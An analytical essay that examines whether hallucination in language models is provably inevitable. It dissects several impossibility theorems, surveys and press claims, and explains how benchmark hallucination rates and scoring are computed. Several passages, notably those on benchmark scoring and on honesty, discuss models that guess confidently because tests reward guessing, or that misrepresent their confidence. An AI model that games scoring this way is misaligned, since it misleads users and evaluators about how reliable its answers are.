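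In practice, models are still far from matching their wording to their confidence. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a version of the faithfulness measure that weights all confidence levels equally, where 0.5 means that wording is unrelated to confidence. Training seems to help. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that its measure of metacognitive performance rose throughout training in two 8-billion-parameter models. But Yona and colleagues warn that a model could learn to imitate uncertain language, for example by hedging whenever a name is rare, without any sensitivity to its own confidence.

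The feasibility claim is compatible with two published impossibility theorems. One, in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), concerns a question that has an answer in one world and none in another. Its definition of "epistemic honesty" requires the model to answer in the first world and abstain in the second. A model that sees only the question must behave the same way in both, so if it answers at least 90 per cent of the time in the first, it abstains at most 10 per cent of the time in the second. The proof is sound, but its standard of honesty depends on which world the model is in, while the model's beliefs are the same in both. The model could report those beliefs faithfully in either world by saying that it doesn't know whether the question has an answer.

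*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* comes closer to using an internal standard. Under its conditions, which include several components of a model competing to contribute a fact they all encode, the combined answer carries more confidence than the components justify. This is a flaw in how the model forms its confidence, but if that confidence reflects what the model believes, a statement expressing it is still sincere.

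### A question with no sincere yes or no

For one kind of question, the standard for a correct answer changes with the model's answer, yet every answer the model can give is wrong. An example is "Will you answer no to this question?" when the model may say only "yes" or "no". If it answers "yes", it has said that it will answer "no", which is false. If it answers "no", it has said that it won't answer "no", which is also false.

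The question is old in logic. Colomina-Almiñana and Stinga (2018), in *Boolos' Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever in Its Purest Form*, discuss a version of it in a puzzle about three gods, including one who always tells the truth and one who always lies. The truthful god cannot answer it, while the lying god can give either reply. They exclude such questions because the rules require every god to respond. Other authors allow them and let the truthful god stay silent or let his head explode.

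For the belief definition, it isn't enough that both answers are false. What matters is what the model expects itself to say.

| The model expects to say | It says | Is the answer false? | Does it contradict the model's belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes | Yes |
| "No" | "No" | Yes | Yes |
| "Yes" | "No" | Yes | No |
| "No" | "Yes" | Yes | No |
| Has no expectation | Either | Yes | No |

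Suppose a model must answer "yes" or "no" to the question "Will you answer 'no'?" Either answer will be false. If the model expects to say "yes", it believes that the correct answer is "no". If it then unexpectedly says "no", it states what it believed and makes an honest mistake. The model says something it knows to be false only if it correctly predicts its own answer.

A model can know how likely it is to give each answer without knowing which one it will give. Suppose it knows that it will say "no" with a probability of 50 per cent. Whichever word it says, it gave the resulting claim a probability of 50 per cent, so it did not disbelieve that claim. If it instead knows that it says "no" only 5 per cent of the time, then the other 95 per cent of the time it says "yes" and makes a claim that it considered only 5 per cent likely. A model that is forced to answer can therefore avoid knowingly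 saying something false by choosing between the two words with equal probability, but its answer will still be false.

This is a small version of the diagonal argument. Because "you" refers to whichever model receives the question, one sentence is enough for every model, whereas Xu and colleagues need a new ground-truth function for each. The feasibility argument does not cover this question. A model can copy a belief into words if the belief does not depend on those words, but here the correct answer is always the word the model does not say, so it has no such belief to copy.

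The problem disappears if the model may decline to answer. It can stay silent, or say that neither "yes" nor "no" would be true. Strictly, "I don't know" would be a poor way to decline, because a model that foresees giving this reply knows that it will not answer "no". There are infinitely many such questions, since adding irrelevant text to one makes another, but users have little reason to ask them.

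### The inevitability that survives

A model that states only what it believes and otherwise abstains never contradicts its beliefs. In the example, it answers 800 of the 1,000 questions, repeating misprints in 40 of those answers, and declines the other 200. Abstention has a drawback under the ground-truth definition, since Imamura proves that no computable system can avoid errors and still answer every question that a sufficiently strong theory settles. It has no comparable drawback when hallucination is defined by the model's beliefs, because the model can still express every belief it has.

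The trivial claim carries over to beliefs. If a model believes the misprint but gives every possible text a positive probability, it will occasionally assert some other date. The probability of this can be arbitrarily small, and a program with access to the model's beliefs could remove such answers altogether by checking each answer against them.

Inevitability under the belief definition also depends on requiring the model to answer. A model that correctly predicts its own reply cannot sincerely answer yes or no to the self-referential question, but this is a worst-case claim about one unusual kind of question. The sampling argument supports a claim about how often hallucination occurs in practice if users or tests require a definite answer when the model considers no answer likely. No theorem about truth or training data prevents developers and users from dropping that requirement.

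## How results about different things become one claim

Most people who have heard that hallucination is inevitable have heard that several independent proofs agree, but have not read any of them. The table lists the premises of that argument and gives the meaning of "hallucinates" in each.

| Step | Claim | What "hallucinates" means |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | For every computable model, there is a ground-truth function on which it hallucinates | Returns a string other than the one the function assigns |
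| Premise 2 | Every computable model that must answer hallucinates on infinitely many questions about whether programs stop | Gives the wrong verdict on a program |
| Premise 3 | A calibrated base model hallucinates at a rate close to the singleton rate, or higher | States a falsehood about an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday |
| Premise 4 | For many collections of languages, a generator that covers everything valid must hallucinate | Gives some probability to a string outside the target language |
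| Conclusion | Every language model hallucinates | Tells people plausible falsehoods |

Each premise fairly summarizes a theorem, but the conclusion does not follow from them. Only premise 3 concerns ordinary plausible falsehoods, and it covers only calibrated models. The conclusion also covers models that are badly calibrated, that may decline to answer, or that produce only some of the valid outputs.

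The papers also differ on which errors count as evidence. Kalai and Vempala write that mistakes about systematic facts, such as sums, "may not be considered hallucinations at all", because people often class them as errors of reasoning or arithmetic. Xu and colleagues regard a test of listing strings of two letters as confirming premise 1. That task is purely systematic, so failures at it might not be hallucinations in the sense of premise 3.

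Kalai and Vempala remark that there is no clear agreement on what counts as a hallucination, so they assume an idealized world of clear-cut facts, where the same statements would count as hallucinations under most definitions. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues "side-step these definitional tangles" by proving their theorem for an abstract set of errors. Whoever applies the theorem decides what goes into the set. This is a sound way to prove one theorem, but it doesn't let anyone combine the result with a theorem about a different set.

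### Surveys that add the results up

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, the November 2025 survey by Mohsin and colleagues, explicitly makes the composite argument. It groups the results under computability, uncomputability and statistical learning, and concludes that they "together establish hallucination as an inevitable feature of any learning system" in open-ended domains. Over a few pages, "hallucination" refers first to disagreement with a constructed function, then to wrong verdicts on programs, and then to factually incorrect answers to random questions.

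The statistical part does not establish as much as Mohsin and colleagues claim. In their main formula, a model's error rate is at most its error rate on a sample plus a term that grows with the model's complexity. This term stays large for big models and rare facts, as they point out, but a large upper limit is compatible with any error rate below it, including zero. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) derives upper limits of the same type and also presents them as showing why eliminating hallucination may be inherently difficult.

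Another of the survey's results, that a model with a finite description must disagree with some function, is trivially true. A model that gives one answer per prompt computes a single function, so every other function disagrees with it somewhere, however long or short its description. A further theorem gives a minimum number of examples for learning *m* unrelated yes-or-no facts. It doesn't show that errors are unavoidable, since a learner that has seen all *m* facts can store them.

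The proof that each model errs infinitely often also contains a minor error. Mohsin and colleagues intend question number *k* to defeat model number *k* mod (*k* + 1), the remainder after dividing *k* by *k* + 1. That remainder is always *k*, so the construction guarantees each model only one wrong answer. Using an order in which every model recurs infinitely often repairs the proof, so the theorem still holds.

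Mohsin and colleagues try to connect undecidability with practice by saying that users naturally ask questions like "Will this loop terminate?", which makes the resulting hallucinations practically relevant. But undecidability concerns all programs taken together. A loop that counts from 1 to 10 obviously stops, and the theorem does not imply that a model will get it wrong. Nor does it show how often people write loops that are hard to judge. Mohsin and colleagues also describe a refusal to answer as revealing "incompleteness", so by their account a model that declines has not hallucinated.

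In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Manuel Cossio defines hallucination as plausible but nonfactual content and then restates the theorems of Xu and colleagues. The meaning changes within a single row of his summary table. The column for the theorem's statement includes the words "there exists a computable ground truth function". The next column, for real-world implications, omits the function and presents the theorem as confirming that "current and future LLMs will always exhibit some form of hallucination".

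Gumaan uses several standards for hallucination. His formula for extrinsic hallucination covers any output that the input does not entail, even if it is true, but in his prose he requires that no accessible source can verify the output. When he defines the risk of hallucination, he compares the output with a ground-truth function.

He then illustrates the theorem of Xu and colleagues with a model that never saw some rare fact in training and may guess when asked about it. That example fits Kalai and Vempala's theorem better. A developer can fix the model's ignorance of a rare fact by adding it to the data, but more examples don't help against the diagonal proof, which constructs a ground truth that every later state of the model also gets wrong somewhere.

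Gumaan adds that failures will occur unless the model is as powerful as the "oracle" that supplies the truth, which he considers unrealistic. But the theorem assumes that the ground-truth function is computable, so an ordinary program can serve as this oracle.

### From the paper to the headline

Press accounts of the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues went further than the surveys. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* that OpenAI says language models will always hallucinate. Computerworld ran a headline saying OpenAI had admitted that hallucinations are "mathematically inevitable". In its library guide *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, Illinois Tech tells students, "We now know that LLM hallucinations are inevitable", and lists both the Computerworld article and the paper as references.

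Kalai and colleagues argue against this view in their paper. They name three works that argue for inevitability, including Jones's 2025 article in *Nature* and the paper by Xu and colleagues, and answer with their example of a database and calculator that says "I don't know" to everything else. In 2026 they described hallucination as an outcome of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". Kalai and Vempala had already explained their own warning in 2024 by noting that developers were reducing hallucination after pretraining but making calibration worse, which is consistent with the theorem.

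The researchers' own wording also contributes to the misreading. Kalai and Vempala put "Must Hallucinate" in their title. The abstract of the 2026 paper says that facts without repeated support in the training data "yield unavoidable errors", and a reader has to notice that the sentence is about initial pretraining. A published summary of Vempala's December 2025 talk on his work with Kalai and colleagues says within a few lines that pretrained models "must hallucinate" on content they cannot classify and that a better scoring scheme is supposed "to eliminate hallucinations". Without the word "pretrained", these two statements would contradict each other.

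The Computerworld article, which FlowingData quotes, lists three factors that "made hallucinations inevitable": rare information, models too limited for a task, and computationally intractable problems. Each has its own remedy. A model can abstain on a rare fact or look it up. A better model can count letters that a poor one miscounts. For an intractable problem, such as decrypting a coded message without the key, Kalai and colleagues explicitly treat "I don't know" as a valid answer.

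An article from the business school IMD mixes in a fourth idea when it calls an invented financial figure "a Gödelian inevitability", in which a system that tries to be complete becomes inconsistent. Gödel's theorem is about formal theories that contain arithmetic, and a claim about a company's revenue is not an undecidable sentence in such a theory. Inventing a figure also doesn't make a system inconsistent, because the system can repeat the same false figure without contradicting itself. The article allows an exception, "unless the system says, 'I don't know'", which means that hallucination is not inevitable.

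### Errors of generalization in an open world

Bowen Xu agrees that hallucination is inevitable but rejects the diagonal argument for it, because he does not regard arbitrary errors as hallucinations. In his example, a tester asks a model for 1 + 1. When the model answers 2, the tester insists on 3. Once the model learns to answer 3, the tester wants 4, and later the tester rejects even "I don't know." Any learner would fail in such a world, so we would learn nothing about a learner from its failure.

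The illustration is a little unfair to Xu and colleagues. Their ground truth fixes the answer to each question, so a model can learn the answer to 1 + 1 and keep it. But Bowen Xu's complaint does apply to how their proof makes the truth depend on the model's answers.

He uses "hallucination" for only two kinds of error. In false memorization, the model contradicts its training data. In false generalization, it misses an answer that is absent from the data but that a person could infer. Read strictly, this definition excludes the standard example of a hallucination, a wrong guess about someone's birthday. Nobody can infer the birthday of Ida Brandt's brother from other facts, so a wrong guess about it is neither kind of error. Kalai and Vempala's theorem, however, covers exactly this kind of guess.

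His own argument for inevitability has three steps:

1. In an open world, the future may not follow the regularities of the past.
2. So no learner can guarantee that its generalizations will be correct.
3. So false generalizations are inevitable.

The third step goes from "may be wrong" to "must be wrong", which the example of Russell's turkey does not justify. The step would hold if "inevitable" meant only that nothing guarantees the absence of errors. But the conclusion would then be trivial, because Bowen Xu introduces the open-world assumption as one that rules out such guarantees. His definition of hallucination does not support the stronger conclusion that errors must occur.

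The definition works against his argument. He excludes outdated answers, which arise because "past regularities no longer apply to the present situation". But the open-world assumption adds exactly this possibility, that the future breaks with the past. By this wording, even the turkey's mistake might not be a hallucination. He could reply that the turkey's rule, that food always comes, was false from the start.

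Bowen Xu also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which, roughly, no learning method is better than another when averaged over all possible truths. For yes-or-no questions, this averaging makes every unseen answer a coin toss, so a learner would get ten unseen questions all right only once in 1,024 attempts. Errors would then be practically certain, but this argument requires a world without patterns. Xu says he does not mean such a world, because no agent could adapt to it.

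Bowen Xu's conclusion would follow from a milder premise, that each new generalization has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance of making 10,000 of them without an error would then be at most 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000. This is probably why his conclusion seems so plausible. But this probabilistic argument needs an estimate of risk, which the open-world assumption does not provide, and it applies only to a system that keeps answering. Xu accepts "I don't know" as a way to avoid error when he criticizes other proofs, but not in his own argument.

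### Four demands on one answer

The theorem in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, by Michal Karpowicz, concerns how a model combines what its components encode. An ideal answer would have four properties:

- It reports the components' knowledge truthfully.
- It carries no more confidence than they supply.
- Every relevant component contributes to it.
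- It is the best answer that the available knowledge allows.

If a question makes the components compete over a fact that they all hold, no method of combining them can achieve all four properties. The theorem does not determine which of the properties will fail.

Karpowicz illustrates the trade-off with a question about the outcome of talks between two countries. The model has learned that the talks took place and that one side wanted a trade agreement, but not how they ended. It could invent an agreement that cuts tariffs by 15 per cent, or it could report those two facts and state that it has no information about the outcome. He objects that users may find the second answer irritating and unsatisfying. If that is the only drawback, a model can avoid the falsehood by giving the second answer.

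He uses "hallucination" in two senses. A note on terminology gives the usual one, which is output that is incorrect, inconsistent or unsupported by the training data. For the theorem, he defines it as a violation of ideal principles of inference that shows up as excess confidence. This second sense has little to do with truth, as we can see from Jensen's inequality, which he uses for components that output probabilities. Suppose two components give the next word probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Their penalties, measured by the negative natural logarithm, are 0.22 and 1.61, which average 0.92. If the model averages the two probabilities to 0.5, its penalty is 0.69. The combined forecast therefore has a lower penalty than the components do on average, and the difference is the same whether the word makes the sentence true or false.

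Karpowicz writes that his theorem does not prove that any output is incorrect or show that every model or every query must fail, and that the amount of excess confidence depends on how one divides the model into components. Mohsin and colleagues nevertheless cite his paper under computability theory, for the claim that no enumerable class of models can answer all computable queries, although his central theorem comes from the economics of eliciting private information. Adding that theorem to the composite argument would introduce a fifth meaning of "hallucination".

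### When several proofs can support one conclusion

Taken together, the theorems are at most a reason to suspect that perfect reliability is hard. A defender of the composite argument might say that it doesn't need a single definition, because if people study a problem in several ways and always find an obstacle, it is reasonable to expect one, just as independent measurements support each other in science. But measurements support each other because each might be mistaken, and they are unlikely to all be mistaken in the same way. A valid proof doesn't need this kind of support, and a valid proof about something else can't provide it.

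To prove a common conclusion, one can argue by cases. Suppose that theorem *i* shows that every model *m* which meets a condition $C_i$ fails in the sense $H_i$:

$$C_i(m)\Rightarrow H_i(m).$$

Such theorems together prove that every model in some class fails in a single sense *H* if every model in the class meets at least one of the conditions and each failure $H_i$ is also a failure in the sense *H*.

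Let *H* mean that the model gives someone false information about the actual world. Premises 2, 3 and 4 do not apply to the database with a calculator, because it is badly calibrated, lacks breadth and abstains when it has no answer. Premise 1 applies because the system is computable, but it shows only that the system disagrees with a function constructed to contradict it, which is not the same as giving anyone false information. The argument by cases therefore fails for this system.

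The results together support a narrower conclusion, that a system which must give a definite answer to every question will sometimes be wrong. Turing's result shows that any such system misjudges whether some programs halt. Missing information also leads to errors. If a model has to name the birthdays of 100 people it knows nothing about, its chance of getting them all right is about one in 10²⁵⁶. In both arguments, an error is a wrong answer about the actual world, and the system is required to answer. The conclusion is less striking than the headline claim because it includes that requirement.

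### Stating the reference world

Liu and colleagues hope to prevent such confusion by making people specify their terms. Anyone who speaks of hallucination should state a reference world *W*, a view (the part of that world that the model can see) and a conflict policy *P* for sources that disagree. Given an input *x*, every claim *c* is then true, false or unknown, and an output *y* with claims *C*(*y*) hallucinates if

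$$\exists c\in C(y):\ T_{W,P}(x,c)=\text{false},$$

where *T* is the function that labels the claims.

Two issues of the newspaper disagree about Ida Brandt's birthday, so the conflict policy matters. If the register of births overrides newspapers, the misprinted date counts as false, but under a policy like Bang and colleagues' rule, both dates are acceptable.

The table applies the scheme to four theorems. Strictly, the view includes only the information available to a model while it answers. In Liu and colleagues' example of a question about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the view is empty because the model must answer from memory alone. The third column therefore gives what the model can learn from instead.

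| Theorem | Reference world | What the model can learn from | Conflict policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, any computable model | A function that contradicts the model | Examples of that function | The function overrides everything, even arithmetic |
| Kalai and colleagues, birthdays | One random date for each person | Correct examples and abstentions | None needed |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, breadth | An unknown language from a known list | Valid strings | None needed |
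| Imamura, provable and refutable sentences | What a theory proves or refutes, with all else unknown | Anything, including the axioms | None needed |

The composite argument is much harder to make when the results are written this way. Anyone combining the first two rows has to explain why an error in a world that contradicts the model is also an error about people's birthdays. Karpowicz's theorem has no row because excess confidence is not a false claim. The definition could cover excess confidence only if the model stated its confidence as a checkable number.

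But the scheme leaves out much of what separates these theorems, including whether the world was fixed before the model, whether the model may abstain, and how often it errs. Two people could agree on *W*, the view and *P* and still confuse a single wrong answer with a wrong answer to every fifth question. Liu and colleagues also concede that open-ended questions have no complete reference world, and they suggest using a bounded source such as a dated copy of Wikipedia. That would measure agreement with the copy, so a model that repeated an error in the copy would still pass.

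Their account of incentives is less clear. They distinguish a false picture of the world from errors of incentive, in which a model may detect its own uncertainty but still answer confidently because its training rewarded confident answers. They say their definition covers only the false picture, but the formula counts every false claim, whatever its cause. They also later write that a model with an excellent picture of the world could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements.

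The difference affects whether DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai count as hallucinations. Under the formula, they do. If the model registered its uncertainty and guessed because tests reward guessing, the prose definition excludes them, along with many of the errors that Kalai and colleagues think remain in deployed models. Liu and colleagues reply to the incentive account that abstaining does not repair a faulty picture of the world. An agent whose picture of a web page lacks the "Submit" button may say that it is unsure, but it still cannot submit the form. This objection concerns usefulness, since the agent has not hallucinated by their own definition.

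## What measured hallucination rates count

Anyone who measures how often models hallucinate has to decide what to check their answers against and how to count "I don't know". For its AA-Omniscience benchmark, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, checks answers against authoritative publications and doesn't count abstention as an error. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search engine or other tools. They are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

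Every question has a short, exact answer, and another language model grades the replies. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as no attempt. If a model gives *i* incorrect and *p* partially correct answers and abstains *a* times, its hallucination rate is

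$$\frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

This formula gives the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to answer correctly, so it measures how readily the model guesses when it does not know. Dividing *i* by the number of all questions would show how often the model is wrong.

This is the ground-truth definition with abstention allowed, but the "truth" is a reference answer that a fallible automated agent took from a publication. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised "ambiguous or erroneous" questions for version 1.1, released in October 2026. Until then, a model could have lost points for answering such a question correctly.

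### A lower rate with more wrong answers

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstains | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90 | 6 | 4 | 6/10 = 60% |
| Model Y | 40 | 24 | 36 | 24/60 = 40% |

Model Y has the lower rate but gives four times as many wrong answers. A model that always gives an exact answer and gets one question in 1,000 wrong has a rate of 100 per cent, because it guessed on the only question it could not answer.

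The rate does rank models by how many wrong answers they give if they get the same number right. When Jackson and colleagues published their results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81 per cent and Grok 4's was 64 per cent, which works out at about 49 and 39 wrong answers per 100 questions.

The leading models of autumn 2026 differ in how much they know. The table combines figures from two Artificial Analysis sources, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the live results page *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. Some entries are calculated from the published net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

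| Model and effort | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | About 12% | About 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | About 65% | About 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 4 to 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | About 2% | 4% |

Opus 5.5 is a real counterpart to Model Y, with a lower rate than Fable 5.2 but about five more wrong answers per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports similarly high rates for OpenAI's newest models at maximum effort: 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol. But only Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly than Astra, so Astra's high rate applies to relatively few questions.

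The term "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, defines it as the share of all answers that are wrong, but reports an accuracy of 54 per cent and a hallucination rate of 88 per cent. These figures don't fit that definition, because right and wrong answers would add up to 142 per cent.

The rate also depends on settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11 per cent at high effort but 4 per cent at medium effort. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, has one of the lowest rates, at 8 per cent. This is possible because a model that knows little can still get a low rate by declining to answer whatever it does not know.

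### How well confidence separates right from wrong

Gemini 4 Argon makes few mistakes, but it answers only about half of the questions. Ideally, a model would withhold its wrong answers and give the right ones. To do this, it needs higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones, which calibration does not guarantee. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 60 per cent of the time and assigns every answer a confidence of 0.6. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to withhold.

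A common score for this ability is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The score is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect separation. In the studies that Yona and colleagues review, it is typically between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. One study found an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. Another found only 0.68 to 0.72 for biographies written by GPT-4o-mini. Writing them resembles answering questions about obscure facts.

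To illustrate this tradeoff, Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a score of 0.71 that is wrong 25 per cent of the time. Cutting its errors to 5 per cent required discarding 52 per cent of its correct answers. If both error rates are shares of all questions, the effect on 100 questions is as follows.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 75 | 25 | 0 |
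| Withholds its less confident answers | 36 | 5 | 59 |

The model's hallucination rate under the AA-Omniscience formula would fall from 100 to about 8 per cent, but 5 of the 41 answers it still gives, or 12 per cent, would be wrong. With a score of 0.85, the model would have to discard about 28 per cent of its correct answers. It would lose less than 5 per cent of them only with a score of 0.95 or more, which Yona and colleagues say is far above what any reported method achieves on tasks that depend on knowledge.

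One conjecture is that models may fundamentally lack the ability to separate truths from errors perfectly. The evidence is empirical and consists of scores for particular models, some now old, and particular ways of measuring confidence. A better method could score 0.95 without contradicting any proof.

Yona and colleagues cite inevitability theorems as support, under the heading "The Theoretical Ceiling", but these theorems do not limit the score. A model can come close to Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on errors by memorizing known birthdays and guessing the rest. If it is certain of the memorized dates and gives each guess a probability of 1/365, its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, so it could withhold every guess and lose almost no correct answers. Yona and colleagues also credit Kalavasis and colleagues with proving that output diversity must fall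 drastically once the hallucination rate drops below a critical threshold. The theorem about exact breadth contains no such threshold, because it concerns whether a generator gives any probability to invalid strings.

Guo and Li's theorem comes closer to proving a limit on separation, because their model assigns exactly the same confidence to some non-facts as to the facts it has stored. But the theorem concerns patternless facts and a fixed amount of memory, and a model with more memory per fact confuses fewer non-facts with facts.

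Some recent progress fits poorly with the conjecture that a model must give up many correct answers to make fewer errors. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose modestly. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because the newer model may also know more, and the correct answers it gained could offset those it now withholds.

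### Scoring that rewards guessing

Many developers would rather have the model in the first row of the simulation, which answers everything, and Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks encourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that guesses whenever it is unsure scores higher than an otherwise similar model that always signals its uncertainty.

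Suppose two models each know the answers to 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. One declines to answer the other 200 and scores 800. The other guesses, gets about half of them right, and scores about 900, although it has also given about 100 wrong answers. Developers who train models to do well on tests scored this way will therefore tend to produce models that guess.

Under the confidence threshold *t* that Kalai and colleagues want tests to state, each wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *q* then has an expected score of

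$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer that is 90 per cent likely to be right is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average, and one that is 60 per cent likely to be right is worth 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. In the yes-or-no test, the guesser now scores about 900 − 300 = 600, while the honest model still has 800.

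The AA-Omniscience net score deducts one point per wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of one half. That threshold is too low to favour caution in the simulation by Yona and colleagues.

| | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 75 | 50 | 0 |
| Withholds its less confident answers | 36 | 31 | 21 |

The cautious policy scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is about two points or more. Whether it is better for users likewise depends on how much a wrong answer harms them.

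On a net score of this kind, a model that abstained from every question would score 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested, but add that total abstention is rare in practice, since even the most reluctant model attempted 42 per cent of the questions.

Kalai and colleagues warned in 2025 that a few extra hallucination tests would not be enough as long as the main benchmarks penalize uncertainty. Artificial Analysis has since made a limited change to its main benchmark, the Intelligence Index. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, AA-Omniscience makes up 15 per cent of the index, with 10 per cent for accuracy and 5 per cent for avoiding hallucination. Four other tests, worth 45 per cent in total, score each attempt as a pass or a fail, so a model gains nothing by declining. One of them is a version of Humanity's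 Last Exam. In a separate index for decision models, Artificial Analysis uses a multiple-choice version of the same exam with an option to decline.

The 5 per cent component can also lower a model's score when it learns more, because the hallucination rate rises when a correct answer replaces an abstention. A model with 79 correct answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions, roughly the result for Fable 5.2, has a rate of 12/21, or 57 per cent, and gets 7.90 + 2.14 = 10.04 points towards the index. If it learns the answer to one of the questions it declined, its rate rises to 12/20, or 60 per cent, and its points fall to 8.00 + 2.00 = 10.00. The loss is tiny, but the model has become more useful and no less reliable. A component based on wrong answers as a share of all questions would not have this flaw.

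### When the training data are the standard

HalluLens, the benchmark by Bang and colleagues, measures extrinsic hallucination against the training data. Jackson and colleagues contrast it with their own benchmark and say it measures contradictions of the input or the training data. This account is narrower than Bang and colleagues' usage, which also covers unsupported statements such as the description of the nonexistent bookstore. The same answers get different verdicts under the two standards.

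| What the model does | By authoritative publications | By training data |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a misprint from its data | Wrong | No hallucination |
| Gives an answer that has become outdated since training | Wrong | No hallucination |
| Guesses correctly without support in its data | Correct | Hallucination |
| Describes a bookstore that does not exist | Does not arise | Hallucination |

The last row differs because every AA-Omniscience question is supposed to have exactly one correct answer. A model that always invents details when asked about nonexistent things could therefore still do well on it. Outdated answers probably add little to the measured rate, because fewer than 2 per cent of the original questions concern facts that first became public in 2025.

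Under the training-data standard, a grader cannot recognize a lucky guess from the answer alone. The grader would have to search the training data, which most developers keep private. A tester can avoid this search by asking about texts that nearly every model was trained on, or about things the tester has made up.

The training-data standard can, however, separate two causes of error that AA-Omniscience counts together. If a model gets a fact wrong that is in its training data, it failed to learn or recall the fact, perhaps for lack of memory, as in Guo and Li's theorem. Other errors occur because the fact was never in the data. The lower bound for birthdays comes from these errors, so a test limited to facts in the training data would miss them.

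### Matching measurements to theorems

Benchmark results can neither support nor refute a worst-case theorem. The ground-truth function that Xu and colleagues construct to contradict a model would exist even if that model answered all 3,000 questions in version 1.1 correctly. Wrong answers, however many, would not make the theorem more certain, and they would more likely come from gaps in the model's knowledge than from the limits of computability.

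Kalai and colleagues' lower bound concerns how often models err, so measurements could in principle test it. Such a test would use the share of all prompts that a model answers wrongly, not the AA-Omniscience rate. The bound assumes that test prompts come from the same source as the training data, whereas Artificial Analysis selects questions that leading models find difficult. The bound also subtracts miscalibration, which can be large in a model that has learned to abstain. So Gemini 4 Argon's wrong answers to 2 per cent of prompts would not contradict a singleton rate of 20 per cent, nor would Claude Opus 5.5's 17 per cent confirm one. A proper test requires control over the training data, as in Miao and Kearns's experiments.

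Error rates on a sample of real prompts would be closer to what Suzuki and colleagues' positive theorem describes. But that theorem guarantees a low rate only with enough training data, so a high measured rate could always mean that the model was trained on too little.

Claims about honesty require evidence of what the model believes, which MASK collects by asking again in a neutral setting. Artificial Analysis asks each AA-Omniscience question only once, so a wrong answer could be an honest mistake, a guess or a knowing falsehood, and all three count the same. The difference matters because the model is told to answer only if confident. A model that guesses anyway misrepresents its confidence, while one that firmly believes a misprint is following the instruction. Repeating each question a few times would help tell these cases apart, since a guessing model would often change its answer,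 as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday.
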